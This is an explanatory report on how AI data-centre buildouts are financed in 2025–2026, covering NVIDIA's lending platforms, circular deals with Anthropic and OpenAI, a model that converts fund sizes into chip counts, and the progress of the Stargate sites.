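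Loans against chips predate the current boom. In August 2023 the American neocloud CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone. Many later loans to neoclouds have been delayed-draw loans, which let the borrower draw the money in stages as it buys equipment. The announced size of such a loan is a maximum, and the chip orders follow over months or years. Lenders usually want a signed customer contract first, so the same purchase can appear both as a lab's rental commitment and as a neocloud's loan.

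### NVIDIA's $500 billion platforms

NVIDIA's August 2026 plan would make this type of borrowing available to many more of its customers. The company signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, each of which would set up a pool of money for AI labs, neoclouds and other businesses. In its press release, NVIDIA promises these customers "attractive rates". Many of them want chips but cannot borrow as cheaply as the hyperscalers, so lower interest rates would let them order more or sooner.

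The firms have not published the terms, but the partners' statements give a broad outline. A platform would lend or invest against NVIDIA equipment, and the customer would pay over time. The press release also mentions revenue linked to usage. If payments vary with usage, the investors would share the risk of weak demand. Goldman Sachs described its role as both investment and distribution, which suggests that it would sell some of the debt to other investors.

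NVIDIA says the $500 billion is neither its own revenue nor a commitment to any single customer, and no firm has given its share or a date. BlackRock and KKR already work with NVIDIA through the AI Infrastructure Partnership and Helix, so some projects may count towards more than one total. Broadcom has a similar but smaller plan with Apollo and Blackstone, the $35 billion AI XPV Platform. Converge Digest's *Broadcom, Apollo, and Blackstone Launch AI XPV Platform* describes access to capital as a new barrier for customers building clusters that cost tens of billions of dollars. Apollo and Blackstone may be offering money from some of the same clients to customers of rival chip designers.

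NVIDIA may also take on some of the risk by supporting the resale value of the equipment in certain projects, covering up to 25% of each project. If it did so for all $500 billion, its exposure would be up to $125 billion. NVIDIA has not committed to anything near that amount, because it will decide project by project, and it describes the support as limited.

Even so, a 25% guarantee could remove most of a lender's risk. In the Valor example, if NVIDIA had guaranteed the equipment's value at 25% or more of its original price, the lenders could have counted on $1.35 billion. Their possible loss after three years would have been about $240 million instead of $1.6 billion. As NVIDIA says, the lenders would still check the customer, but they would lose less if they misjudged it.

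NVIDIA has made firmer promises outside the platforms. Its guarantees of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus cover the data centre, power and transmission, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. With limited exceptions, the campus will host only NVIDIA equipment, so the guarantee also helps keep out competitors' chips. NVIDIA also guarantees up to $3.5 billion of other neoclouds' data-centre leases, Jon Peddie Research reports. NVIDIA itself has signed data-centre leases of about 15 years, which it expects to pass on to other companies.

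Adding the theoretical $125 billion to the two existing caps gives $233.5 billion, about 3.6 times the $65.3 billion profit NVIDIA earned in its most recent quarter. This comparison understates the risk to NVIDIA, because the guarantees would cost most when tenants were failing and used chips were cheap, and its sales of new chips would probably be falling then too.

None of the seven companies appears to have announced a final agreement by early December 2026. According to Gillespie, Jensen Huang told reporters that he had approached only six firms and that none had turned him down. He has since resigned, and NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, is interim chief executive (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). NVIDIA's third-quarter sales do not show whether the platforms are working, because customers probably placed most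 of those orders before August.

### Circular financing in numbers

The November 2025 deal between NVIDIA, Microsoft and Anthropic is a good example of circular financing because the companies published the main sums. NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. If both investors pay in full and Microsoft spends half of the $30 billion on NVIDIA equipment, Anthropic would receive $15 billion in investment and NVIDIA would receive $15 billion in sales. The half is an assumption, since the companies have not published the real share.

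| Company | Pays | Receives | Cash result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $10 billion for Anthropic shares | $15 billion for chips | $5 billion more, before the cost of making the chips |
| Microsoft | $5 billion for Anthropic shares and $15 billion for chips | $30 billion for cloud computing | $10 billion more, before buildings, power and staff |
| Anthropic | $30 billion for cloud computing | $15 billion for shares | $15 billion less |

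NVIDIA would record $15 billion of revenue and, at its current gross margin of 74.8%, about $11 billion of gross profit. The $10 billion investment would not reduce that profit, because NVIDIA would record the shares as an asset. If Anthropic later failed, NVIDIA would write down the shares, but it would already have recorded the sales.

Anthropic has to find the remaining $15 billion elsewhere. If its customers provide it, the suppliers have prepaid half of the purchase in exchange for shares. If other investors provide it, the purchase depends on Anthropic continuing to raise money. The share purchases, the cloud contract and the chip sales total $60 billion of announcements and revenue, but only $15 billion comes from outside the three companies.

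NVIDIA also buys cloud services from its customers. It has promised to spend $29 billion on them, up from $13.7 billion a year earlier, and some of its newer arrangements with neoclouds involve sharing revenue, according to Hudson Labs. A neocloud can use a cloud contract with NVIDIA to borrow money for NVIDIA chips, then rent some of those chips back to NVIDIA. NVIDIA needs computing for its own research, so the size of these contracts alone does not show how much of the spending is support for customers.

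### AMD's warrants for OpenAI

AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, used its own shares to win OpenAI as a customer. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million shares, about 10% of AMD's shares at the time, for one cent each.

OpenAI earns the warrants in portions. The first depends on the first gigawatt and the others on further purchases, up to six gigawatts. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial milestones, and AMD's share price must reach a series of targets, ending at $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD expected revenue of tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt, so at $600 a share the warrants could offset a large part of what OpenAI pays.

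The warrants work like a discount that grows if AMD does well. AMD pays no cash, but its existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. OpenAI can sell the shares to help pay for the chips, so some of the money may come from stock-market investors who buy AMD shares because of the OpenAI deal. The discount is more visible than in NVIDIA's deals, because American accounting rules generally require a company that gives shares to a customer in connection with sales to deduct their value from its revenue. NVIDIA buys shares in its customers and records them as an asset, so it deducts nothing unless it pays more than they are worth.

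The warrants also depend on chips being in use, so they are stronger evidence of demand than an investment made before any purchase. But OpenAI can stop buying after the first gigawatt and lose only the warrants it has yet to earn, unless the private contract includes other penalties. The six-gigawatt announcement did not commit AMD to producing that volume of chips.

### Does circular financing inflate demand?

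Financing from chipmakers may inflate demand for chips, because a lab with a chipmaker's money can order more than its own customers would pay for. Chipmakers and their suppliers may then build factories to meet those orders. If the lab runs out of money, the chipmaker loses both the value of its shares in the lab and future sales to the lab. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to its customers in the late 1990s, and its sales and loans both suffered when several of them failed. Investors had similar worries about AI in November 2025, which Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, summarized to Fortune as "Is this demand real?"

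NVIDIA bought an average of about $21 billion of shares in other companies per quarter in the six months to July 2026, equal to 22% of its $96.2 billion in sales in the second of those quarters. Even if customers had spent all of that money on NVIDIA products, more than three-quarters of the sales would have come from other sources. This comparison leaves out guarantees and borrowing, however. If customers used the $21 billion as equity and borrowed in the same proportion to equity as Valor did, it could support purchases of about $60 billion.

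NVIDIA replies that demand comes from labs, businesses and countries building AI services, and that its new platforms bring in independent investors who will check each project. On this view, supplier finance mainly brings purchases forward. A lab may be sure it will have enough customers in 2028 but still have to pay for the data centre in 2026, and a chipmaker can judge the risk of financing that gap better than most lenders. Rising rental prices for older chips support this argument, since an oversupply should push them down.

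Investors who check a project are less independent if NVIDIA protects them from part of the loss. Rental prices depend partly on labs that rent with their suppliers' money, so they don't measure what demand would be without that money.

A better test is whether a lab can cover its computing payments with income from customers other than its own suppliers. The measure is that income, minus costs other than computing, divided by the computing payments due in the same year. A result above one means that customers can pay for the chips and the suppliers' money only affects the timing. Below one, the lab needs new investment or loans to keep buying. A low result is normal for a young company, so the trend over several years matters more than any single figure.

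OpenAI said at the end of March 2026 that its revenue was $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Its computing plan implies average spending of $120 billion a year, five times that revenue, before staff and other costs. Most of the spending probably falls in later years, which would make the early gap smaller. OpenAI also forecast revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, nearly twelve times the March rate. If it reaches that figure, its suppliers will have brought forward purchases that customers eventually paid for. If it falls well short, some of the chips ordered for it will need other users.

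Anthropic looked stronger on the same test. By April 2026 its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year. Its $100 billion commitment to Amazon averages $10 billion a year, and the $30 billion Azure contract would add $6 billion a year if it lasted five years. Anthropic's revenue was nearly twice the combined $16 billion, but it also has to pay Google, other providers and its staff. Some of its customers are start-ups that depend on venture capital. They are outside the circular financing between suppliers and labs, but a downturn that stopped investors from funding the labs could also reduce these customers' spending.

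## Converting dollars into gigawatts and chips

Investors announce dollars, but developers plan sites in gigawatts and chipmakers plan production in chips. This formula converts the size of a fund into the number of AI accelerators it could pay for:

> Chips = fund size × share spent × share going to data centres ÷ (1 − share financed by debt) ÷ cost per gigawatt ÷ power per chip

Multiplying the fund's size by the two shares gives the amount of its own money that reaches data-centre projects. Dividing that by one minus the debt share adds the lenders' money, as in the Valor lease. Dividing the total by the cost per gigawatt gives the power capacity, and dividing that by the power per accelerator gives the number of accelerators. Funds usually publish only their size, so the other terms have to come from comparable deals and analysts' estimates.

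### How much of a fund reaches a building site

The share spent is the part of the announced sum that investors pay out in the period under study. Amazon and Google agreed to pay Anthropic $15 billion of their combined $65 billion immediately, or 23%. NVIDIA expected to pay $18 billion of its promised $25 billion in stock purchases by January 2027, or 72%. A ten-year fund may eventually call nearly all of its committed capital, so a range of 25% to 100% is reasonable.

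The data-centre share is the part of that spending that pays for new sites and the machines inside them. Purchases of existing developers, such as Aligned, do not count towards it. NVIDIA said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026) that roughly 70% of AI venture capital is spent on computing. That figure is best read as a ceiling because it includes rent for existing chips. In IE University's survey, data centres accounted for $43 billion of the $118.5 billion in sovereign AI deals, or 36%. A range of 20% to 70% covers most cases.

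The debt share varies with the type of borrower. The AI Infrastructure Partnership planned $30 billion of equity and up to $100 billion including loans, so debt could reach 70% of the total. Valor's financing covered 65% of the equipment it bought. The assumed upper limit of 80% is slightly above both deals. A hyperscaler paying from its profits may borrow nothing. If the announced sum already includes debt, the debt share in the formula must be zero. Otherwise the formula would turn the partnership's $100 billion into $333 billion.

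### What a gigawatt costs

OpenAI and its partners promised to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of American capacity over four years, or $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI restated the plan in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). Estimates from 2026 range from about $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt.

The highest estimate comes from NVIDIA. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told analysts in August that a gigawatt cost $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years earlier, although he also spoke of "$50 billion data centers" in the same call. He put NVIDIA's possible sales per gigawatt at $18 billion for its Hopper generation of chips (which includes the H100), $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, the newest. Nine months earlier, in NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he had given $20 billion to $25 billion for Hopper and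 about $30 billion for Blackwell. The lower figures for the older chips make the rise to Rubin look steeper, which helps NVIDIA's case to investors that its share of each site is growing.

In late 2025 the research firm Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity cost $35 billion with Blackwell chips, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Its estimate for Rubin was $47.3 billion in June 2026, as reported by 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, but by October it had cut that to $39.5 billion, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Much of the cut came from lowering the assumed price of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside each GPU, from $48 to $30.60 per gigabyte. Some of it came from a narrower definition of the rack, which no longer included some external storage.

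Mujtaba reported in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* that Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, also put Rubin data centers at $47 billion per gigawatt. Liu's figures of 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each match Bernstein's June estimate exactly, so they probably don't support it independently.

The October estimate splits the cost of a one-gigawatt Rubin site as follows. The site totals are Bernstein's equipment prices per rack multiplied by 3,557 racks.

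| Part | Cost per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their high-bandwidth memory | $16.6 billion | 42% |
| Networking | $4.2 billion | 11% |
| Other rack equipment, such as processors, ordinary memory and storage | $6.0 billion | 15% |
| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion | 11% |
| Power equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Cooling | $1.8 billion | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
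| Total | $39.5 billion | 100% |

The racks therefore take about two-thirds of the money, and the GPUs alone take two-fifths. NVIDIA's figures also imply two-thirds ($40 billion of $60 billion), and Carpinelli and colleagues estimate the same share for a Blackwell site ($3 million of every $4.5 million). *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), however, uses a total of $35 billion to $60 billion but assigns $14 billion to $18 billion to electrical infrastructure alone, more than Bernstein allows for everything outside the racks. On that split, a fund would buy noticeably fewer chips.

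Some of the disagreement may come from power generation. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that the site buys its electricity, so they leave out the cost of a power plant. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres, reports in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) that at least three of Stargate's seven American sites will have their own gas plants, which probably makes them more expensive to build.

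### How much power a chip needs

Stargate's site at Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings designed for 50,000 Blackwell chips each, on 1.2 gigawatts of facility power. Dividing 1.2 gigawatts by 400,000 chips gives 3 kilowatts per chip, which covers the chip itself and its share of the surrounding processors, memory, networking and cooling.

Power per chip is similar at other sites. OpenAI expected to run more than 2 million chips on more than 5 gigawatts, or about 2.5 kilowatts each. NVIDIA's estimate for the Ohio campus, 1.5 million GPUs on 4.25 gigawatts, works out to 2.8 kilowatts each. Bernstein's model for Rubin implies a higher figure, 3.9 kilowatts per GPU, based on a 72-GPU rack that draws 220 kilowatts and racks that account for 78% of the site's load. At that rate, the Ohio campus would hold about 1.1 million Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA may have counted only the power used by computers, but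 that would explain only part of the difference.

Mixing up measures of power can also distort the chip count. The developer of Stargate's site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI estimates to be about 2 gigawatts of facility power in the Texas heat. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the power draw of an eight-GPU server at 7.3 kilowatts on average and 8.5 at most, before cooling. Builders have to size the site for the maximum, so dividing its capacity by the average would overstate the number of chips by 16%.

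### A $50 billion fund

Suppose a $50 billion fund spends 80% of its money and puts half of that, $20 billion, into data centres. If lenders supply 70% of each project's cost, the fund supports about $67 billion of projects. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that pays for 1.3 gigawatts, or about 440,000 chips at 3 kilowatts per chip.

If the fund instead spends only half its money and puts 40% of that into data centres, they receive $10 billion, or 20% of the headline figure. With 50% debt, that supports $20 billion of projects, 0.4 gigawatts and about 130,000 chips. The announcement would be the same in both cases. Halving the money that reaches data centres accounts for a factor of two in the difference in chips, and the lower debt share accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7.

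The next table starts from the 440,000-chip case and changes one term at a time.

| Term | Starting value | Range | Fewest chips | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent | 80% | 25% to 100% | 140,000 | 560,000 |
| Share going to data centres | 50% | 20% to 70% | 180,000 | 620,000 |
| Share financed by debt | 70% | 0% to 80% | 130,000 | 670,000 |
| Cost per gigawatt | $50 billion | $35 billion to $60 billion | 370,000 | 630,000 |
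| Power per chip | 3 kW | 2.5 to 3.9 kW | 340,000 | 530,000 |

Debt changes the number of chips most, by a factor of five, and its effect grows as the debt share rises. Raising the share from zero to 10% adds 11% to the number of chips, while raising it from 70% to 80% adds 50%. If lenders refuse to go above 70%, the share spent matters slightly more than debt. The engineering terms matter least, although analysts argue about them in the most detail. Setting every term to its least favourable value gives about 11,000 chips, and setting every term to its most favourable value gives 2 million. Few funds would be at the extreme on every term, but the range is a good reason to distrust a single figure.

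The debt share also depends on finding a tenant. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, including investors' required return. The estimate assumes Blackwell servers, grid electricity and a 14% allowance for cooling and losses. The fund's 1.3 gigawatts of facility power would then cost about $10 billion a year, roughly a third of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in April 2026. Without a tenant that could pay this, lenders would be unlikely to provide 70%, and the number of chips would fall towards the lower case.

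### Why newer chips change the count

The cost per gigawatt and the power per chip should be for the same generation of chip. Stargate's $50 billion per gigawatt is an average over sites that will use several generations, while Abilene's 3 kilowatts per chip is for Blackwell. Multiplying the two gives $150,000 per chip, including its share of the building, power and cooling. The table instead uses matching figures derived from Bernstein's estimates and applies each pair to the same $67 billion of projects. The Blackwell row uses the 2025 estimate, and the other rows use the October 2026 estimates.

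| Accelerator | Cost per gigawatt | Power per chip | Cost per chip, all included | Chips from $67 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell | $35.0 billion | 2.3 kW | $82,000 | 810,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | $39.5 billion | 3.9 kW | $154,000 | 430,000 |
| AMD MI455X | $35.7 billion | 4.4 kW | $158,000 | 420,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $39.0 billion | 1.6 kW | $62,000 | 1,070,000 |
| OpenAI Jalapeno | $34.6 billion | 1.8 kW | $62,000 | 1,070,000 |

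The original estimate of $150,000 per chip is close to the Rubin figure, but partly by luck. Compared with Bernstein's figures for Rubin, it assumes too high a cost per gigawatt and too little power per chip, and these errors offset each other. For Blackwell, it gives little more than half the chips that Bernstein's costs would allow. OpenAI's and Google's chips are smaller than NVIDIA's newest, so a fund that buys them gets more than a million chips, which an observer could mistake for more than twice as much demand.

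Converting to H100-equivalents removes some of this confusion. Epoch AI counts Abilene's 400,000 Blackwell chips as 1 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each. A Rubin rack reportedly performs 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as a Blackwell rack with the same number of GPUs, so a Rubin GPU is worth about 8.75 H100-equivalents. The same $67 billion therefore buys about 2 million H100-equivalents of Blackwell or 3.8 million of Rubin, though the Rubin purchase includes only a little over half as many chips.

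Counting 8-bit operations, a gigawatt of Rubin has about 2.1 times the capacity of a gigawatt of Blackwell. NVIDIA's own comparisons show much larger gains. In July it claimed that Rubin handles about 10 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per megawatt as Blackwell, according to *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026). In August it claimed 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell Ultra, a later version of Blackwell. Results like these depend heavily on the model and on how fast users want answers.

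### When the chips would be needed

The 440,000 chips would not all be ordered at once. Sites usually open one building at a time, so chips arrive in batches. Construction at Abilene began in the second quarter of 2024, and in April 2026 Epoch AI expected it to finish in the third quarter of 2026. It projected that the five other large Stargate sites would take about three years to build. The fastest builders aim to be much quicker. Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was targeting 12 months to reach gigawatt scale at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

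Suppose the fund starts a third of its projects at the beginning of each year from 2027 to 2029, and each project takes three years and receives its chips evenly over the second and third years. The fund would need no chips in 2027, about 74,000 in 2028, 148,000 in each of 2029 and 2030, and 74,000 in 2031. NVIDIA announced in August that Amazon's cloud business plans to deploy 2 million more NVIDIA GPUs in about two years. In its busiest years, the $50 billion fund would need about 15% as many chips per year as Amazon's cloud business.

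By 2029 the fund would probably be buying a successor to Rubin. Huang expects NVIDIA's sales per gigawatt to keep rising with each generation. If the total cost per gigawatt rises too, the same money will pay for fewer gigawatts, though each may provide more computing power. A chip count for 2030 based on Blackwell is therefore likely to be too high, even if the fund spends every dollar on schedule.

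### Purchases that would have happened anyway

The formula gives the number of chips a fund helps to pay for, which can exceed the number it adds to total demand. If a hyperscaler was going to build a data centre with its own money and a state fund buys half the project, the number of chips stays the same. Economists call the fund's purchases displaced demand when they replace someone else's, and additional demand when nobody would otherwise have made them. The number of additional chips is the formula's result multiplied by one minus the share that other money would have bought.

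Nobody can observe that share directly, but the customer's finances give some indication of it. NVIDIA expects about a quarter of its business in the next year to come from AI labs that it supports with its own balance sheet. It describes its other customers as investment-grade companies, which can borrow cheaply, or customers backed by one. If the fund's projects had the same mix, and only the labs depended on outside help, about 110,000 of its 440,000 chips would be additional. This estimate is crude because labs can sometimes find another investor, and even a company with good credit can borrow only so much.

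Huang argued in November 2025 that hyperscalers could fund hundreds of billions of dollars of spending entirely from cash flow, because the chips improve existing businesses such as search and advertising. On that view, outside money mostly replaces cash the hyperscalers would have spent anyway. The argument weakens as their budgets grow, and NVIDIA expects the five largest to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. A hyperscaler that sells part of a data centre can also use the cash to build another, in which case the buyer's money leads to new orders for the second site.

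Sovereign money may add more new capacity when governments spend it at home. NVIDIA argues that a country will give land and power to a local cloud company in ways it would not for a foreign hyperscaler, so some of these sites might not exist without state support. In the United States, many developers compete for the same sites, so a new investor is more likely to displace another. When OpenAI gave up a planned expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. If demand stays roughly the same when one buyer leaves, it may not rise much when another arrives.

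### When chip supply is fixed

Additional demand cannot produce more chips if factories are already full. A simple market, with round numbers for easy arithmetic, shows what happens instead.

Suppose factories can make 8 million chips this year. Buyers want 8 million at a price of $40,000, and 100,000 fewer for each $1,000 increase in price. A new fund then wants 440,000 chips at any price. Total demand at $40,000 is now 8.44 million chips, but factories can make only 8 million.

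| Case | Price per chip | Chips made | Chips for the fund | Chips for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fund arrives | $40,000 | 8.00 million | 0 | 8.00 million |
| Supply fixed, price free to rise | $44,400 | 8.00 million | 0.44 million | 7.56 million |
| Supply fixed, price held down | $40,000 | 8.00 million | Depends on the queue | Depends on the queue |
| Supply can grow | $42,200 | 8.22 million | 0.44 million | 7.78 million |

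If the price can rise, it climbs 11%, enough for other buyers to give up the 440,000 chips the fund orders. The total number of chips doesn't change, but chipmakers' revenue rises by $35 billion. That is more than the fund itself pays, because every buyer pays the higher price. A chipmaker's revenue can therefore grow even when it sells no more chips.

If sellers hold the price at $40,000, buyers wait instead. The 440,000 unfilled orders equal about 20 days of production, so the average wait grows by that much. Sellers may then favour customers with long contracts or close ties, and a fund's place in the queue would matter more than the fund's size.

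In the last case, manufacturers have had time to expand, and they make another 100,000 chips for each $1,000 increase in price. The price rises by half as much, and production grows by 220,000 chips, half of the fund's order. How many more chips new money produces therefore depends on how much manufacturers expand as the price rises, compared with how much other buyers cut back.

The chip market showed signs of both higher prices and longer queues in 2026. NVIDIA's customers forecast purchases that would double its sales in its 2028 financial year (roughly calendar 2027), but in August NVIDIA expected enough supply for growth of only about 70%, which would leave about 15% of the demand unmet. It expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that year. CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) reported that by June 2026 buyers were waiting 12 to 15 months for an order of 1,000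 GPUs, and that the hourly rent for NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, had risen from $2.63 to $5.10. The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four NVIDIA GPUs by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal.

NVIDIA is raising its prices from early 2027, citing the cost of memory. It attributes the memory shortage largely to AI construction, so the new money is bidding up the price of components as well as chips. NVIDIA's gross margin was 75% in the quarter to July, and in August it expected 72% to 73% in its 2028 financial year despite the higher prices. Much of the increase would therefore go to memory makers rather than NVIDIA.

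Shilov reported that in November NVIDIA raised its forecast for that year and revised its pricing strategy because of rising costs. The higher forecast could mean more chips, higher prices or both. With GPUs and their memory at 42% of a site's cost, an 11% rise in their price makes a gigawatt nearly 5% more expensive and reduces the number of chips the example fund can buy from 440,000 to about 425,000.

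Money spent in 2027 is therefore likely to mostly raise prices and change the order in which buyers receive chips. Money committed now for a site that opens in 2030 is more likely to increase the number of chips made, if suppliers believe the commitment early enough to build the factories.

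## What happened to five large announcements

Several of the largest commitments of 2025 are now old enough to compare with what their sponsors have built, signed or paid for. The five below come from Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia, and OpenAI and its partners.

| Announcement | Original terms | Position in December 2026 | AI chips in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate (January 2025) | $500 billion and 10 gigawatts in the US within four years | One site fully or nearly in use, six at earlier stages | 300,000 confirmed, probably 400,000 |
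| NVIDIA's letter of intent with OpenAI (September 2025) | Up to $100 billion, paid as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts | A $30 billion share purchase instead | None known under the letter |
| OpenAI's total for computing (November 2025) | About $1.4 trillion over eight years | About $600 billion by 2030 | Overlaps with the other rows |
| Abu Dhabi campus (May 2025) | 5 gigawatts | Two finished buildings, for 200 megawatts | None known |
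| Humain (May 2025) | About $10 billion with AMD, and up to 500 megawatts of NVIDIA systems | Loans for 25 megawatts of chips and a large grid connection | Unknown |

### Stargate

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. They said they would invest $500 billion, the first $100 billion of it immediately. Stargate was then a public pledge with one building site, in Abilene, Texas.

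The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed over terms of the Stargate joint venture, such as where to build, and had cut their near-term goal to one small data centre by the end of the year. OpenAI went ahead with Oracle on plans for another 4.5 gigawatts. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, these plans were apparently outside the joint venture and did not involve SoftBank, although OpenAI still called the locations Stargate sites. The name had come to cover several separately financed deals.

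The Oracle agreement of July 2025 was much firmer than the pledge. According to OpenAI (2025), it covered up to 4.5 gigawatts and was worth more than $300 billion over five years. Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI pays to use them, so the $300 billion is mostly rent. At Stargate's average of $50 billion per gigawatt, Oracle and the site developers would spend about $225 billion to build the same capacity. A tally of AI investment could include either sum.

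Epoch AI found that by April 2026 Stargate had seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts of planned facility power. The table includes later evidence where available.

| Site | Planned facility power | Start of construction | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Spring 2024 | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026, the other two probably running since November |
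| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Summer 2025 | First building likely to be running in August 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2025 | Under construction in September 2026, completion likely in late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Summer 2025 | Frame and roof of the first building up in March 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Early 2026 | Foundations in February 2026 |
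| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2025 | Foundations in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Late 2025 | Some cleared land in February 2026 |

On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that four of the eight buildings at Abilene were running, or 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. Five days later Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational. That is the IT power of two buildings, so Epoch AI halved its estimate to 0.3 gigawatts. Satellite images had shown four buildings that looked complete, but a building can look finished for weeks before the machines inside it are working.

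On 10 September Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told analysts that OpenAI had received six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two started running around 1 November. Oracle had given no date for them, so the estimate is based on how long the earlier buildings took. All eight would bring the site to 824 megawatts and just over a million H100-equivalents. At 50,000 Blackwell chips per building, the confirmed total is 300,000 chips and the likely total is 400,000.

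Epoch AI puts the cost of the whole Abilene site at $31.2 billion. If racks took two-thirds of that, as in most estimates of data-centre costs, about $21 billion went to chips and the equipment around them. Abilene is the second-largest by computing power of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks.

Abilene is weak evidence that the pledge caused construction, because builders began clearing the land in May 2024, eight months before the White House announcement. Construction at the other six sites began after the announcement, but there is no evidence yet of working chips at any of them.

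OpenAI gave up an expansion at Abilene that would have enlarged the site to 2.1 gigawatts. Chipmakers probably lost little, because OpenAI decided to put that capacity elsewhere and Microsoft, which took over the adjacent site, will also need chips for its buildings.

Several sites are behind their first schedules. Vantage, the developer of the Shackelford site, planned to hand over the first building in late 2026, but a state filing lists 15 February 2027 as the end of construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing the equipment, which puts the first working chips in August 2027. Epoch AI expects Shackelford to use NVIDIA's Rubin chips, so the site's orders would be for a later generation than Abilene's.

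In September 2025 OpenAI said SoftBank's Lordstown site was on track to operate in 2026, and that Lordstown and Milam together could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months. By April 2026 Epoch AI saw no large-scale data-centre construction at Lordstown, where future data centres are banned. Epoch AI did not expect Milam to be complete until late 2028.

Electricity was another obstacle at Shackelford. The site's first permit for gas engines allowed 709 megawatts, less than half of what it needs. In November 2026 Texas approved a replacement permit for 2,582 megawatts, according to Thomas (2026) in the newsletter of Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects. The state had just resumed approving such permits after a two-month pause. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on stopping all data-centre permits until new rules are in place.

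While these sites were under construction, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a much larger one on the grounds of a former uranium plant in Ohio. The site belongs to SB Energy, a SoftBank company. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the campus's size as 10 gigawatts, but OpenAI's own figure was for at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) puts the campus at 8 gigawatts. Both campus sizes could be right if the computers draw 8 gigawatts and cooling and losses add another 2.

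The lease is binding, but OpenAI doesn't expect the first 800 megawatts until 2028. It expects construction to continue until 2032, three years after the end of Stargate's original schedule. NVIDIA, which has also invested in OpenAI, is guaranteeing the first part of the campus and buying a $1.5 billion stake in the landlord, SB Energy.

OpenAI needs some of its new capacity before 2028. Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts in September 2026 because the gigawatt projects were late. Sites of that size can lead to chip orders sooner, though it would take about 40 of them to match one gigawatt.

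By November 2026, 22 months into a 48-month programme, Stargate had about 1.2 of its 10 gigawatts working, or 12%. If the target refers to IT power, the share is 8%. The Abilene site's cost is about 6% of the $500 billion. These percentages understate progress, because money has already gone into partly built sites and OpenAI also counts some projects by the neocloud CoreWeave. The five large sites under construction are due to add 8.1 gigawatts by the end of 2028, bringing the total close to the target. Meeting that schedule would mean opening nearly seven times Abilene's capacity in about two years, although Abilene alone took two and a half.

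### NVIDIA's letter of intent with OpenAI

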